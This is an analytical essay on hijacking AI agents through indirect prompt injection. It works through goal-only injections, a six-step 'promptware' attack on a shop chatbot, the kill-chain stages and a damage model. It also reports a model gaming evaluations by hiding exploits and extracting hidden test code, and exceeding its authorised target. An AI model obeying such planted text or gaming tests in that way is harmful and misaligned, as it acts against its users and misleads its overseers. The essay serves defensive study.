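# Hijacked AI agents that plan the attack themselves

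## What a hijacked agent gives its attacker

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. To do its work, it has to read text from outside sources, including incoming mail, web pages and other people's code. An attacker can write instructions into that text, hoping the agent will follow them. If the agent adopts the attacker's goal, either instead of its user's or alongside it, the attacker has hijacked the agent.

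Attackers have long tricked programs into doing harm, but an attacker who subverts an ordinary program still has to plan the harm step by step. An attacker who hijacks a competent agent may only have to name a goal, because the agent can work out the steps itself. This depends on whether the agent takes up the goal and, separately, whether it is good enough at long tasks to finish.

### The agent loop

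The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness (the software around the model that assembles its context, runs its tools and enforces permissions) puts the request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model responds with a request to run a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

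The agent appends the README's contents to the text the model uses to choose its next action, so an outsider who can edit the README can write into that text. Any channel that lets outsiders do this is an exposed interface, and a browser agent has many, from calendar invitations to forum posts.

In Codex, the harness gives each item in the prompt a role, and the roles are ranked by priority, with the system's instructions above the user's. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarizes documents from several vendors, which rank web pages, retrieved files and tool outputs last and give them no authority to command anything. Injections would fail if models followed that ranking.

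They keep to it only some of the time. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) explains why by comparing the problem with SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's text to the database separately so that it is never run as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, sees no equivalent for language models, which have no separate place for data and only predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Willison hoped for something like parameterised queries in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), but in an April 2023 update he called the idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

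In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for the cause inside the models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activations which label a passage carried. They then applied the classifiers to users' messages from real chat conversations, relabelled as tool output. In four models, the classifiers still gave these messages an average probability of 76 to 88% of being user text, which shows that style outweighed the label. The strength of this effect also predicted whether attacks worked. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate was 2% where the planted command registered least as user text and 70% where it registered most.

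Models resist many injections. In another of the paper's tests, a plain injection succeeded in at most 2% of trials on every model but one, where it reached 26%. A better disguised version of the same command succeeded in 56 to 70%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised what attacks look like and do not track where text comes from. They ran their classifiers only on models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so their explanation of what happens inside a model may not hold for the largest systems. Some researchers want to change the architecture instead. An ordinary model represents a word with the same internal vector whether it appears in an instruction or in data. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the vectors for data so that the two differ from the start, and reports better separation of instructions from data. This improved score still falls well short of the guarantee that a parameterised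 query provides.

### Direct and indirect injection

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, after Riley Goodside showed that a sentence submitted for translation could make GPT-3 print something else instead of translating it. In this direct form, the attacker is the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat. In the indirect form, the attacker plants instructions in content that an application will retrieve.

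Damianakis and Psounis write the model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the developer's system prompt, u is the user's message and d is data from anywhere else. The model should obey s and u and treat d only as material to process. A direct injection puts the attacker's text into u, and an indirect injection puts it into d. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that in an indirect injection the user is the target rather than the attacker, and that one poisoned page can reach everyone whose application retrieves it.

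*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case OpenAI found while testing its own browser agent. The user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a hostile email in the inbox, followed its instructions and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) classes agent hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests in which an agent with a legitimate user task encounters text directing it to a different, malicious task. CAISI counts a hijack only if the agent completes the malicious task. For studying competence, it is better to count a hijack as soon as the agent adopts the attacker's goal, since a weak agent may adopt the goal and then fail to achieve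 it.

### A deputy that can plan

The underlying pattern is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare that let users name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. A user learned the billing file's name and supplied it, and the compiler wrote debugging output over the billing records. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it could not separate the authority it held for its own work from the authority of whoever was running it. Hardy calls a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its authority on their behalf.

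A hijacked agent mostly fits the description. As *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) puts it, "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes three differences: an agent's decisions depend on its prompt and partly on chance, its authority passes through a chain of people, agents and services, and the hostile request arrives inside a document, whereas Hardy's user had to make an explicit call. Hardy could also repair the compiler by having each user give it a token that both identified a file and authorised writing to it, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks designers can only reduce the risk and limit the damage.

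The agent's ability to plan matters more to the attacker than any of this. Hardy's user had to find out the exact name of the billing file, and could only get the compiler to produce a file with the wrong contents. *Silent Egress* (2026), which studies agents that leak data through web requests, argues that an attacker who works through a model's reasoning doesn't need to know the programming interfaces or the format of their parameters. The attacker describes the behaviour they want in ordinary language, and the model constructs the request. The same planted text can therefore work against different tools.

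### What the attacker borrows

An attacker who hijacks an agent gains its ability to plan, its tools and permissions, its knowledge of the local system, and the trust others place in its identity.

Greshake and colleagues gave an early example of a hijacked model planning for its attacker. They tried to get a user's real name through Bing Chat, using planted text that told the model to be persuasive and avoid suspicion but suggested no technique. A researcher playing the user asked about the weather. The chatbot answered, asked about plans for the next day, learned that the user was a journalist and asked whether they wrote under a pen name. The paper concluded that attackers might only need to outline a goal, but its evidence was qualitative observation of a 2023 chatbot, and the planning consisted of small talk. By December 2025 OpenAI had trained a model to search for injections against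 its browser agent, and this automated attacker could steer the agent through harmful workflows of tens or even hundreds of steps. OpenAI does not say how much of each workflow the injected text spelled out, so it is unclear how much of the planning the agent did.

The most familiar thing a hijacked agent gives its attacker is the use of its tools and permissions. An attacker who writes a malicious web page has no account on the victim's machine, but the agent does. David C advises designers to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. An agent's reach is everything its tools, credentials and data allow it to affect, directly or in combination, and designers can easily underestimate it. In Codex, for example, the sandbox restricts only the built-in shell tool. Bolin notes that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. *Authorization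 Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes an attack that involves two agents. A user authorises the first agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which only requires reading. One message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that deals with finance, but doesn't pass on the read-only restriction. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

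A hijacked agent often already knows what is on the system, which an attacker with only the agent's tools would have to find out. At the start of a conversation, Codex gives the model the current directory, the type of shell, the folders it may write to and the rules for when it must ask for permission. The agent also picks up file names, contacts and appointments as it works. Intruders usually scout a target before they break in, but Brodt and colleagues observe that a hijacked model can do the scouting afterwards, from inside. They make this scouting one stage of a "kill chain" modelled on the analysis of malware. They add that in many attacks the attacker still fixes all the later steps beforehand, for one particular application.

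The attacker also gains the trust of the people and software that deal with the agent. A message from a hijacked email assistant comes from the victim's own account and can imitate the victim's style, so recipients cannot tell it from a real one. In the invoice case, the request passes the payment service's identity check because it comes from the genuine caller. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) studies the same weakness between agents, where an agent with few privileges retrieves and summarizes outside content, then forwards it to one with the power to act. The second agent receives the outsider's words as a report from another agent in the pipeline.

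One of the malicious tasks that CAISI added to its tests uses all four things a hijacked agent gives its attacker. The agent has to find everyone the user has a meeting with and send each of them a personal email containing a link that supposedly leads to the meeting notes. A stranger could send such emails too, but would have to guess the names and meetings and write from an address the recipients don't know.

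### One email, worked through twice

Suppose an AI office assistant can read its user's mail, list and search the folders on a shared drive, and share files. The user asks for a summary of the morning's messages. One is from a caterer who asks to see the guest list for the company's summer party and has hidden instructions to the assistant below the signature.

In the first version, the caterer uses a scripted injection, which spells out the actions: open the folder "Summer party", take the file "Guests" and share it with an outside address. The names come from last year's correspondence, but somebody in the office renamed the folder "Events" in the spring. The assistant follows the instructions, calls its tool with the old name and gets an error. The script doesn't cover this case, so an assistant that does only what the script contains gets stuck and returns to the summary.

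In the second version, the caterer uses a goal-only injection, which gives the assistant an objective (get the guest list to the outside address) but no steps. The assistant lists the folders and finds none with "party" in its name. It then searches the drive for "guests", opens two files, rules out last year's and shares the other. Because the folder has a new name, the assistant needs a few extra tool calls. The caterer doesn't need to know how this office arranges its files, and could send the same email to a hundred other companies.

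That folder was renamed because offices are untidy, not for security, but the untidiness still gives some protection against attackers who have to describe a system correctly from outside. A competent agent removes much of that protection, because coping with renamed folders is part of what makes it useful. It may even make the scripted version work, if it infers from the broken script what the caterer was after and looks for it. The difference between the two kinds of injection therefore matters less the more competent the agent is.

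The goal-only version has drawbacks for the attacker as well. The assistant may choose a clumsy route, pick the wrong file or ask its user which list is meant, which would reveal the attack. It also has to pursue the caterer's goal for longer, and may drop it at any step.

### Cases that are easy to confuse with hijacking

A jailbreak attacks a model's safety training to get content the developer trained it to refuse. Injection, as Damianakis and Psounis define it, overrides the instructions of an application or a user, whatever the content. An attack can be both. The caterer's email is only an injection, because sharing a guest list is an everyday action that no safety training forbids. Better refusals of dangerous requests therefore do little against many hijacks, since the action can look ordinary and the harm comes from who wanted it.

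Misuse by the agent's own user is a separate problem, though the term "confused deputy" can blur the distinction. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies the term to a case in which an employee with no right to see everyone's salaries gets them by asking an agent that has access to the personnel database. Checking the employee's own permissions would stop this, but the same check would not stop the caterer's attack, because the assistant there is working for a user who is entitled to open the guest list. Another case is malware that is already on a machine and starts an agent there. The attacker uses the agent's planning but got in by some other route and does not depend on what the agent reads.

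Finally, a model may be misaligned, meaning that it acts on goals of its own that neither its user nor any outsider gave it. Misalignment can be hard to tell apart from hijacking using the logs alone, because in both cases an agent quietly does something its user never asked for. The difference is where the goal came from. If someone removes the caterer's email from the inbox and runs the task again, a hijacked assistant writes its summary and leaves the guest list alone, whereas a misaligned one could still act against its user's wishes, even with an empty inbox.

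## Threat models in which the attack is planned at run time

The caterer with the goal-only injection wanted the guest list and left the assistant to find a way to get it. *A Jailbroken GenAI Model Can Cause Substantial Harm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes an attacker who leaves the goal open too, because they don't know how the target application works and so can't say in advance what harm is possible there. The injected text tells the application's model to examine its surroundings, think of something harmful to do, and do it. Cohen and colleagues call this an Advanced PromptWare Threat ("promptware" is their word for prompts that work like malware).

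### The shop chatbot

The same paper describes a conventional attack for comparison. An email assistant drafts a reply, checks whether the draft is safe to send, rewrites it if not, and checks again. The attacker sends an email that makes every draft fail the check, so the assistant rewrites forever and runs up charges for calls to the model. To write that email, the attacker has to know that the checking loop exists. Cohen and colleagues assume that the attacker learns this by decompiling the application or tricking it into revealing its prompts.

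The advanced version replaces this knowledge with six steps for the model to carry out. Cohen and colleagues tried it on a chatbot they had built for an imaginary online shop. The chatbot turned customers' requests into database queries and ran them.

| Step | Purpose | What the shop's model did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Escalate privileges | Get past the model's safety training with a jailbreak | Took on a persona that had no rules |
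| 2. Understand the context | Find out what kind of application this is | Recognised an online shop and its own job of helping customers |
| 3. Identify assets | List sensitive or valuable things within reach | Listed customers' names, addresses and phone numbers, and much else |
| 4. List possible harms | Name at least three actions that would profit the user | Named five, from changing prices to deleting customers' data |
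| 5. Choose one | Settle on an action | Chose to change prices |
| 6. Execute it | Carry the action out | Wrote a query cutting every price in the shop by 10% |

None of the attacker's questions mentioned shopping, so an attacker could in principle send the same text to a bank's or a library's chatbot, though Cohen and colleagues did not try it on a second application. The attacker did set the purpose, by requesting actions that would financially benefit the end user, who in this case was the attacker.

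The model's survey of its surroundings was unreliable. The chatbot's instructions described two database tables, one of products and one of accounts. The accounts table held each customer's balance, name, address and phone number. The model also listed credit card numbers, browsing histories and medical records, which were in neither table. The harm it then picked was possible but gave the attacker only a 10% discount, which every other customer also got. The model did not use the column of account balances, which was a more direct route to money.

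The chatbot also explored less than the six steps suggest. It drew up the same plan that it uses for any request, which is to write a query, run it and format the answer. Everything from understanding the context to choosing the harm happened while it wrote the query, in a single reply. The model found the assets by reading its own instructions, where the developers had already described the database. It never used a tool's result to change its approach, as an agent working in a loop would.

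The attacker here was the chatbot's own user, so this is misuse rather than hijacking through outside content. Cohen and colleagues anticipate the objection that a real shop's database would refuse changes from a chatbot. They answer that the database's security is a separate matter, and that the query proves a model can work through an attack in an unknown environment. The query does show that a 2024 model could get from a generic request to a specific harmful action, but one example doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

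The attacker still wrote a good deal of text, which specified no actions but set the order in which the model should reason. A variant in the paper's appendix keeps the questions about context and merges the last three steps into one request to pick a profitable action and do it. Because an application may call the model several times, the text also has the model carry its findings forward in its own output. A current agent keeps a running record of its work and plans without being told how, so an attacker could probably leave out most of these instructions.

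### Why reconnaissance comes after entry

Brodt and colleagues include this kind of attack in their promptware kill chain. A kill chain divides an attack into stages, and defenders can look for a way to stop the attack at each one. Lockheed Martin popularised the idea in 2011 for intrusions into computer networks.

The promptware version has seven stages. A calendar attack on Google's Gemini assistant, which Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, demonstrated on their own accounts, went through five of them:

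1. **Initial access**: the attacker's text enters the model's context. The user asked about upcoming meetings, and the assistant read an invitation with instructions in its title.
2. **Privilege escalation**: the text gets the model to do something it would otherwise refuse. The invitation persuaded the assistant that its job was now to open links.
3. **Reconnaissance**: the model finds out what it can reach. This attack had none.
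4. **Persistence**: the text outlasts the session. The invitation stayed in the calendar, where the assistant could read it again.
5. **Command and control**: the attacker sends the hijacked application new instructions. This attack had none.
6. **Lateral movement**: the attack spreads to other programs, users or machines. The assistant opened the video-call program Zoom on the user's phone.
7. **Actions on objective**: the attacker gets the result. Zoom streamed video of the user.

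The first version of the paper, from January 2026, had only five stages. Brodt and colleagues added reconnaissance and command and control in February.

Network intruders do their reconnaissance first because they have to find a way in. An attacker who plants text on a public website may have nothing to study, since they don't know which application will read it. Once an application reads it, the victim's model can do the reconnaissance by looking for files, databases, other agents and actions it could trigger. Brodt and colleagues attribute this reconnaissance to the prompt itself, but their Lawfare article more accurately says that the stage "relies entirely on the victim model's ability to reason over its context". A better model will therefore do better reconnaissance from the same planted text.

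Other researchers still put reconnaissance before entry. *ChainWatch* (2026), which extends the kill chain to agents connected to outside tool servers, starts with an attacker who probes the available tools and then behaves innocently for a while to build trust. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) likewise describes an attacker who experiments with a system before writing the injection. Reconnaissance can also happen both before and after entry. An attacker could test a commercial assistant on their own account to learn roughly what gets through, then rely on the victim's model to find out what each victim's files contain.

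Security tests usually assume an attacker who needs little of this help. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the attacker knows the agent's full design, including its prompt templates and the format of every tool. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), the attacker knows the user's task and can inspect the public tool interface, but not the model's internals or private instructions. Damianakis and Psounis assume a less informed attacker, who knows whether the target is a chatbot, an assistant or an agent, but not the exact wording of its instructions.

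It makes sense to test a defence against a well-informed attacker. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. But such tests can't measure how much an agent's own scouting helps an attacker, because an attacker who already has the list of tools gains little from an agent that can find it.

### What the survey of 36 cases shows

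Brodt and colleagues applied their kill chain to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and marked the stages each one reached.

| Period | Cases | 2 stages | 3 stages | 4 stages | 5 stages | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| All | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 22 |

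The paper gives the number of attacks that reached four or more stages as "at least twenty-one" in its abstract and at least 15 in its introduction. Its case-by-case table supports 22, and 15 is the count for 2025 and January 2026 alone.

Attacks have come to involve more stages, but that doesn't mean the agent plans more of them. Of the 36 cases, only the shop chatbot is marked for reconnaissance. Even that entry mixes two attacks, because it also lists the denial of service from the endless email loop, which worked only because the attacker knew the application's logic. The calendar attack reached five stages with a script that specified the tool to call, the link to open and the everyday words from the user that would trigger it.

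In two other cases, the attacker could adapt the attack while it was under way, but did the planning personally. In an October 2024 attack, a planted memory made ChatGPT keep fetching new instructions from a GitHub page that the attacker could edit at any time. In a January 2026 attack, Microsoft's Copilot fetched new prompts from the attacker's server.

Most of the recorded attacks were probably scripted, but an empty cell is only weak evidence that a particular attack was. The Bing Chat attack by Greshake and colleagues has no mark for reconnaissance, although the chatbot worked out for itself how to get the user to reveal a name. Brodt and colleagues may have marked the stage only where the injected text explicitly called for it.

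Most of the survey's 36 cases are demonstrations by security researchers. Scripts suit them because they have time to study a product and want an attack that works reliably when they report it to the vendor. A criminal with thousands of unfamiliar targets might well work differently, but few of the cases involve such an attacker. The survey is good evidence that injections now do more than make a chatbot misbehave, but its only evidence on whether agents can plan attacks for outsiders is one laboratory example from 2024.

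### Control in exchange for generality

A scripted attack can already reach many people. Nassi and colleagues estimate that the calendar attack takes a laptop, the victim's email address and less than a day of preparation, and that attacking more people only means sending more invitations. One script works on all the victims because they use the same assistant with the same tools. It would not work on another company's assistant, and Google has since added defences against it. A related script, which told the assistant to open a window in the user's home, works only if the home has an internet-connected window. An attack that the victim's model plans could also work across products, and could survive a redesign that breaks a script.

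Planning at run time matters most to an attacker who can't choose the victim. Nassi and colleagues expect attackers to leave what they call digital mines, such as a fake restaurant on Google Maps with instructions in its name, which could affect anyone whose assistant looks for somewhere to eat. The attacker knows little about the assistant that will find the mine, and so has good reason to let that assistant plan the steps.

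Planning the attack at run time also changes how much effort the attacker needs. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* includes in this effort the number of prompts, the number of exchanges with the model and the work of writing the injected text, and points out that an attacker needs only one success. If the same text works against ten thousand targets, the effort of writing it hardly matters, and even a low success rate may make the attack worthwhile.

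In return, the attacker gives up control over the result. The shop's model might as easily have chosen another item from its list and deleted customers' data, which would have gained the attacker nothing and alerted the shop. The attacker may not find out what happened. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) treats the return channel, through which results get back to the attacker, as a separate component of an attack. A script can specify what to send through this channel, but if the outcome is open, the agent also has to judge what is worth sending.

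How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A burglar who needs a particular window open can't use an agent that may decide to turn on the boiler instead, but a thief who would take anything saleable from any company can tolerate many useless results. For most purposes the caterer's approach looks better than either extreme, because it specifies the result and lets the agent choose only how to achieve it. The difference between scripted attacks and those planned at run time is one of degree, since even one of the calendar scripts told the assistant to delete an appointment at random, which left the choice to the model.

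Command and control lets an attacker adapt the attack without giving up control, since they can see what comes back and send the next instruction. Brodt and colleagues note that it requires a persistent foothold and an application that fetches text from the internet. The attacker also has to make a new plan for each victim, which a competent agent would have done for them.

### Where the comparison with malware fails

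Brodt and colleagues argue that these attacks are now a class of malware. The comparison is useful for thinking about spread, because a message that copies itself from inbox to inbox is a worm whether it is written in code or English. They also note that attackers can skip or merge stages. Still, several stages mean something weaker here than they do for ordinary malware.

Brodt and colleagues count an attack as persistent if a poisoned email or document stays where the application may retrieve it again. Installed malware can restart by itself, whereas the email does nothing until someone's request happens to retrieve it. A stricter definition of persistence would reduce the number of attacks that reach four stages from 22 to 17.

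Jailbreaking a model differs from privilege escalation on a network, where an intruder who becomes an administrator gains new rights. A jailbreak adds no rights, as Brodt and colleagues acknowledge, and only gets the model to use the ones it has in ways it would otherwise refuse. The shop's chatbot could change prices because its developers had let it write to the database. With read-only access, it could have written the same query, but the query would not have changed the prices.

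Some malware is polymorphic, meaning that it changes its form to avoid detection while doing the same damage. Nassi and colleagues apply the word to injections because many wordings can produce one result. When the victim's model plans the attack, one wording can also produce many results. An analyst can often learn what a conventional virus does on every machine it infects by taking it apart. But the text of the shop attack contains nothing about prices, so an analyst would need the logs of each affected application to find out what happened there.

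The comparison with malware is weakest on the source of the attacker's ability. Malware can adapt while it runs. Nassi and colleagues cite Mirai, which took over internet-connected devices and picked its targets as it went. But its developers wrote the rules for picking targets, and running on a more powerful device did not improve those rules. By contrast, nobody wrote a rule telling the shop's chatbot to cut prices. The chatbot's own model worked that out from the attacker's request. A company that replaces its agent's model with a more capable one may therefore make an old injection more dangerous, provided the injection still works on the new model.

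## How damage should grow with competence: a simple model

A more capable model makes an exposed agent better at finishing any goal it takes up, and may also make it better at refusing an attacker's goals. Simple arithmetic shows how much refusal must improve to cancel out the gain in competence. The arithmetic is an illustration, not a published result, and its inputs are invented unless a source is cited.

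### Three factors and a cap

Call each occasion on which an agent reads an attacker's text an exposure. The expected damage per exposure is

D = a × c × h

Here a is the adoption rate, the share of trials in which the agent starts to pursue the injected goal. The completion rate c is the share of adopted goals that the agent completes, and h is the harm done by a completed goal. Multiplying a by c gives the attack success rate. The agent's reach limits h, since an agent that can only read a calendar can't empty a bank account, however well it plans.

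Suppose a fraudster wants an office assistant to redirect a $10,000 payment, which takes 20 actions across the inbox, the shared drive and the accounts. If the assistant adopts the goal in 40% of exposures and completes 12% of those attempts, the expected damage is 0.40 × 0.12 × $10,000, or $480 per exposure.

The formula leaves out harm from failed attempts. A weak agent that sends a stranger the wrong file has still leaked a file, so the formula somewhat understates the damage from weak agents and overstates how fast damage grows with competence.

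### Why completion can rise steeply

If a goal takes t steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability r, then the completion rate is c = r^t. For the 20-step fraud, raising r from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the completion rate from about 12% to about 82%, an almost sevenfold increase.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same assumptions to calculate how many steps an agent can complete with a given chance of success s. The number is ln(s)/ln(r), where r is the reliability of each step. For a 50% chance of success, that is about 7 steps at a reliability of 0.90, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Each tenfold cut in the error rate lets the agent complete a task about ten times longer with the same chance of success.

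With the better assistant, the expected damage from the fraud rises from $480 to $3,280 per exposure if nothing else changes. To keep it at $480, adoption has to fall in the same proportion as completion has risen, to 0.12/0.82, or about 15% of its former level. In this case that means from 40% to about 6%. This break-even point depends heavily on the length of the attack:

| Steps in the attack | Completion at 0.90 per step | Completion at 0.99 per step | Adoption must fall to this share of its former level |
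|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 62% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 15% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% | 0.9% |

An attack that only needs the agent to open a link gains little from a better agent, because a weak one could already do it. The gains also level off for longer attacks. Raising the per-step success rate from 0.99 to 0.999 lifts the 20-step fraud's success rate from 82% to 98%, and adoption has to fall only to 83% of its former level to cancel that gain. The same improvement lifts a 200-step goal from 13% to 82%, so the steepest gains shift to longer attacks as agents improve.

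### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Real agents don't fail independently at a fixed rate, and a single error doesn't always end an attempt. Much of the evidence comes from METR, an evaluation group that rates tasks by how long a human expert needs to complete them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a curve fitted to the agent's results predicts it will succeed half the time.

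In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that METR's early results were explained well by a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. This is the formula r^t with t measured in minutes instead of steps, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

Ord withdrew the idea in February 2026, after a new analysis fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. The curve's shape parameter is 1 if the failure rate stays constant during a task and below 1 if it falls. The agents' values clustered around 0.6. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that agents do better on long tasks, and worse on short ones, than a constant rate predicts.

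But the curve compares different tasks, and a mixture of easy and hard ones can produce the same pattern. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time for half of an attacker's goals and 90% of the time for the other half. Average completion is 47% at 20 steps and 34% at 40, whereas a single constant failure rate would give 22% at 40 (47% squared). The failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant for every goal, because nearly all the successes at 40 steps come from the easy half. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that fitting a Weibull curve, or the kind of curve METR uses, to such data cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

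Zhao then analyzed METR's repeated runs of the same task, which provide information that the curve doesn't. None of the main analyses gave evidence of a falling rate, and for all five frontier models in METR's older data, they gave evidence against a constant or falling one. In the newer data, that evidence disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed on real people. The estimates also depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and a rising rate may only mean that a task's difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time it takes a person.

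The dispute matters less for the break-even point than one might expect. If the fraud again starts at 12% completion and the agent's horizon grows by the same factor as before, a little over ten, a shape of 0.6 gives a new completion rate of about 60%. Adoption then has to fall to 20% of its former level to break even. With a shape of 2, close to Zhao's estimates for frontier models, completion rises to 98% and adoption has to fall to 12%.

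The choice of curve matters much more for anyone who needs near-perfect reliability. Ord notes that two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. Even at 80% reliability, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, found horizons four to six times shorter than at 50%. Users often need high reliability, but an attacker with many targets can tolerate failures. An agent may therefore be good enough for an attacker well before its owner would trust it with work of the same length.

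### Errors and recovery

Better recovery from errors can help an attacker as much as fewer errors. If an agent fails one step in ten but notices and repairs half of its failures, its effective reliability is 0.95 per step, and it finishes 36% of 20-step goals. If it repairs nine in ten, its effective reliability is 0.99, and it finishes 82%.

Older models had the opposite problem, in that one error led to others. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models had the plan and all the facts they needed, so they could fail only in carrying out the plan. The best model tested, Qwen3-32B, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers put wrong totals into a model's history, it made more mistakes later. Models that reason before they answer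 did not have this weakness, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

A scripted injection is a little like this test, because the attacker supplies the plan. With a goal-only injection, the agent can also fail by planning badly. The completion rate therefore starts lower and has more room to rise as models improve.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found a similar decline in nine models, most of them small or old. In one test, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at every link. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded with four links but succeeded only 27% of the time with 16. Across the study's tasks, agents rarely recovered after an error. The paper's projections for longer tasks are less useful. They give 42% success over eight steps at a mean reliability of 0.61, but 0.61^8 is about 2%.

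There is some evidence that newer models recover better from errors. When METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs for the original study, they found that newer agents adapted to mistakes much better, while an older GPT-4 model was more likely to repeat an action that had failed.

Progress in completing attacks may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the time horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with task length. If attacks resemble these tasks, an agent that can complete an attack that takes a human three minutes needs to improve only slightly to complete a half-hour one, but must improve far more to get from half an hour to five hours.

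It is hard to tell how capable the best agents now are. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The strongest models' completion rate for a 20-step attack may already be near its maximum. If so, damage could grow further only through goals that take more steps or cause more harm.

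### Harm moves closer to the cap

A competent agent can also do more harm with the same permissions by combining tools. Designers usually check tools one at a time, but 12 tools form 66 pairs and 220 sets of three. An assistant that can read mail and open web pages may be able to request a password reset on another service, read the email that arrives, and so reach an account that nobody listed among its permissions. Some tests in *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) use such a combination, in which text on a web page leads an agent to take a file from the user's computer and send it out through a chat service.

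A weak agent and a strong one with identical tools have the same reach, but the weak one uses less of it. Suppose an attacker will take anything valuable, and the average harm of a completed attack rises from 20% of the cap to 60% because the stronger agent finds better combinations. If completion also rises from 12% to 82%, adoption has to fall to about 5% of its former level to keep expected damage from rising. If only completion had risen, a fall to 15% would have been enough. An attacker who wants one particular guest list gains nothing from the better combinations, because the list is worth the same however the agent gets it.

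The closest evidence that competent agents find such routes comes from agents that had not been hijacked. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. The model found these routes, which the designers had not meant to leave open, while trying to score well.

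This tendency does not necessarily grow with competence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a test of whether a model exceeds its authority when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. But the test measures restraint, and a model that avoids an unauthorised route while working for its user may still be able to find it. That restraint may not help if an injection persuades the model that the route is part of its task.

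### One text, many victims

An attacker can often put the same text in front of many agents. If each exposure succeeds independently with probability p, which is a × c, the chance of at least one success in n exposures is 1-(1-p)^n. Suppose that only 2% of agents take up the goal of the 20-step fraud:

| Exposures | At least one success, 12% completion | At least one success, 82% completion |
|---|---|---|
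| 10 | 2% | 15% |
| 100 | 22% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 91% | over 99.9% |

Competence matters most here to an attacker with few targets. With 1,000 exposures, an attacker who needs only one success will probably get it from either agent. The expected number of victims still rises from about 2 to 16 with the more competent agent, which matters to a fraudster who profits from each one.

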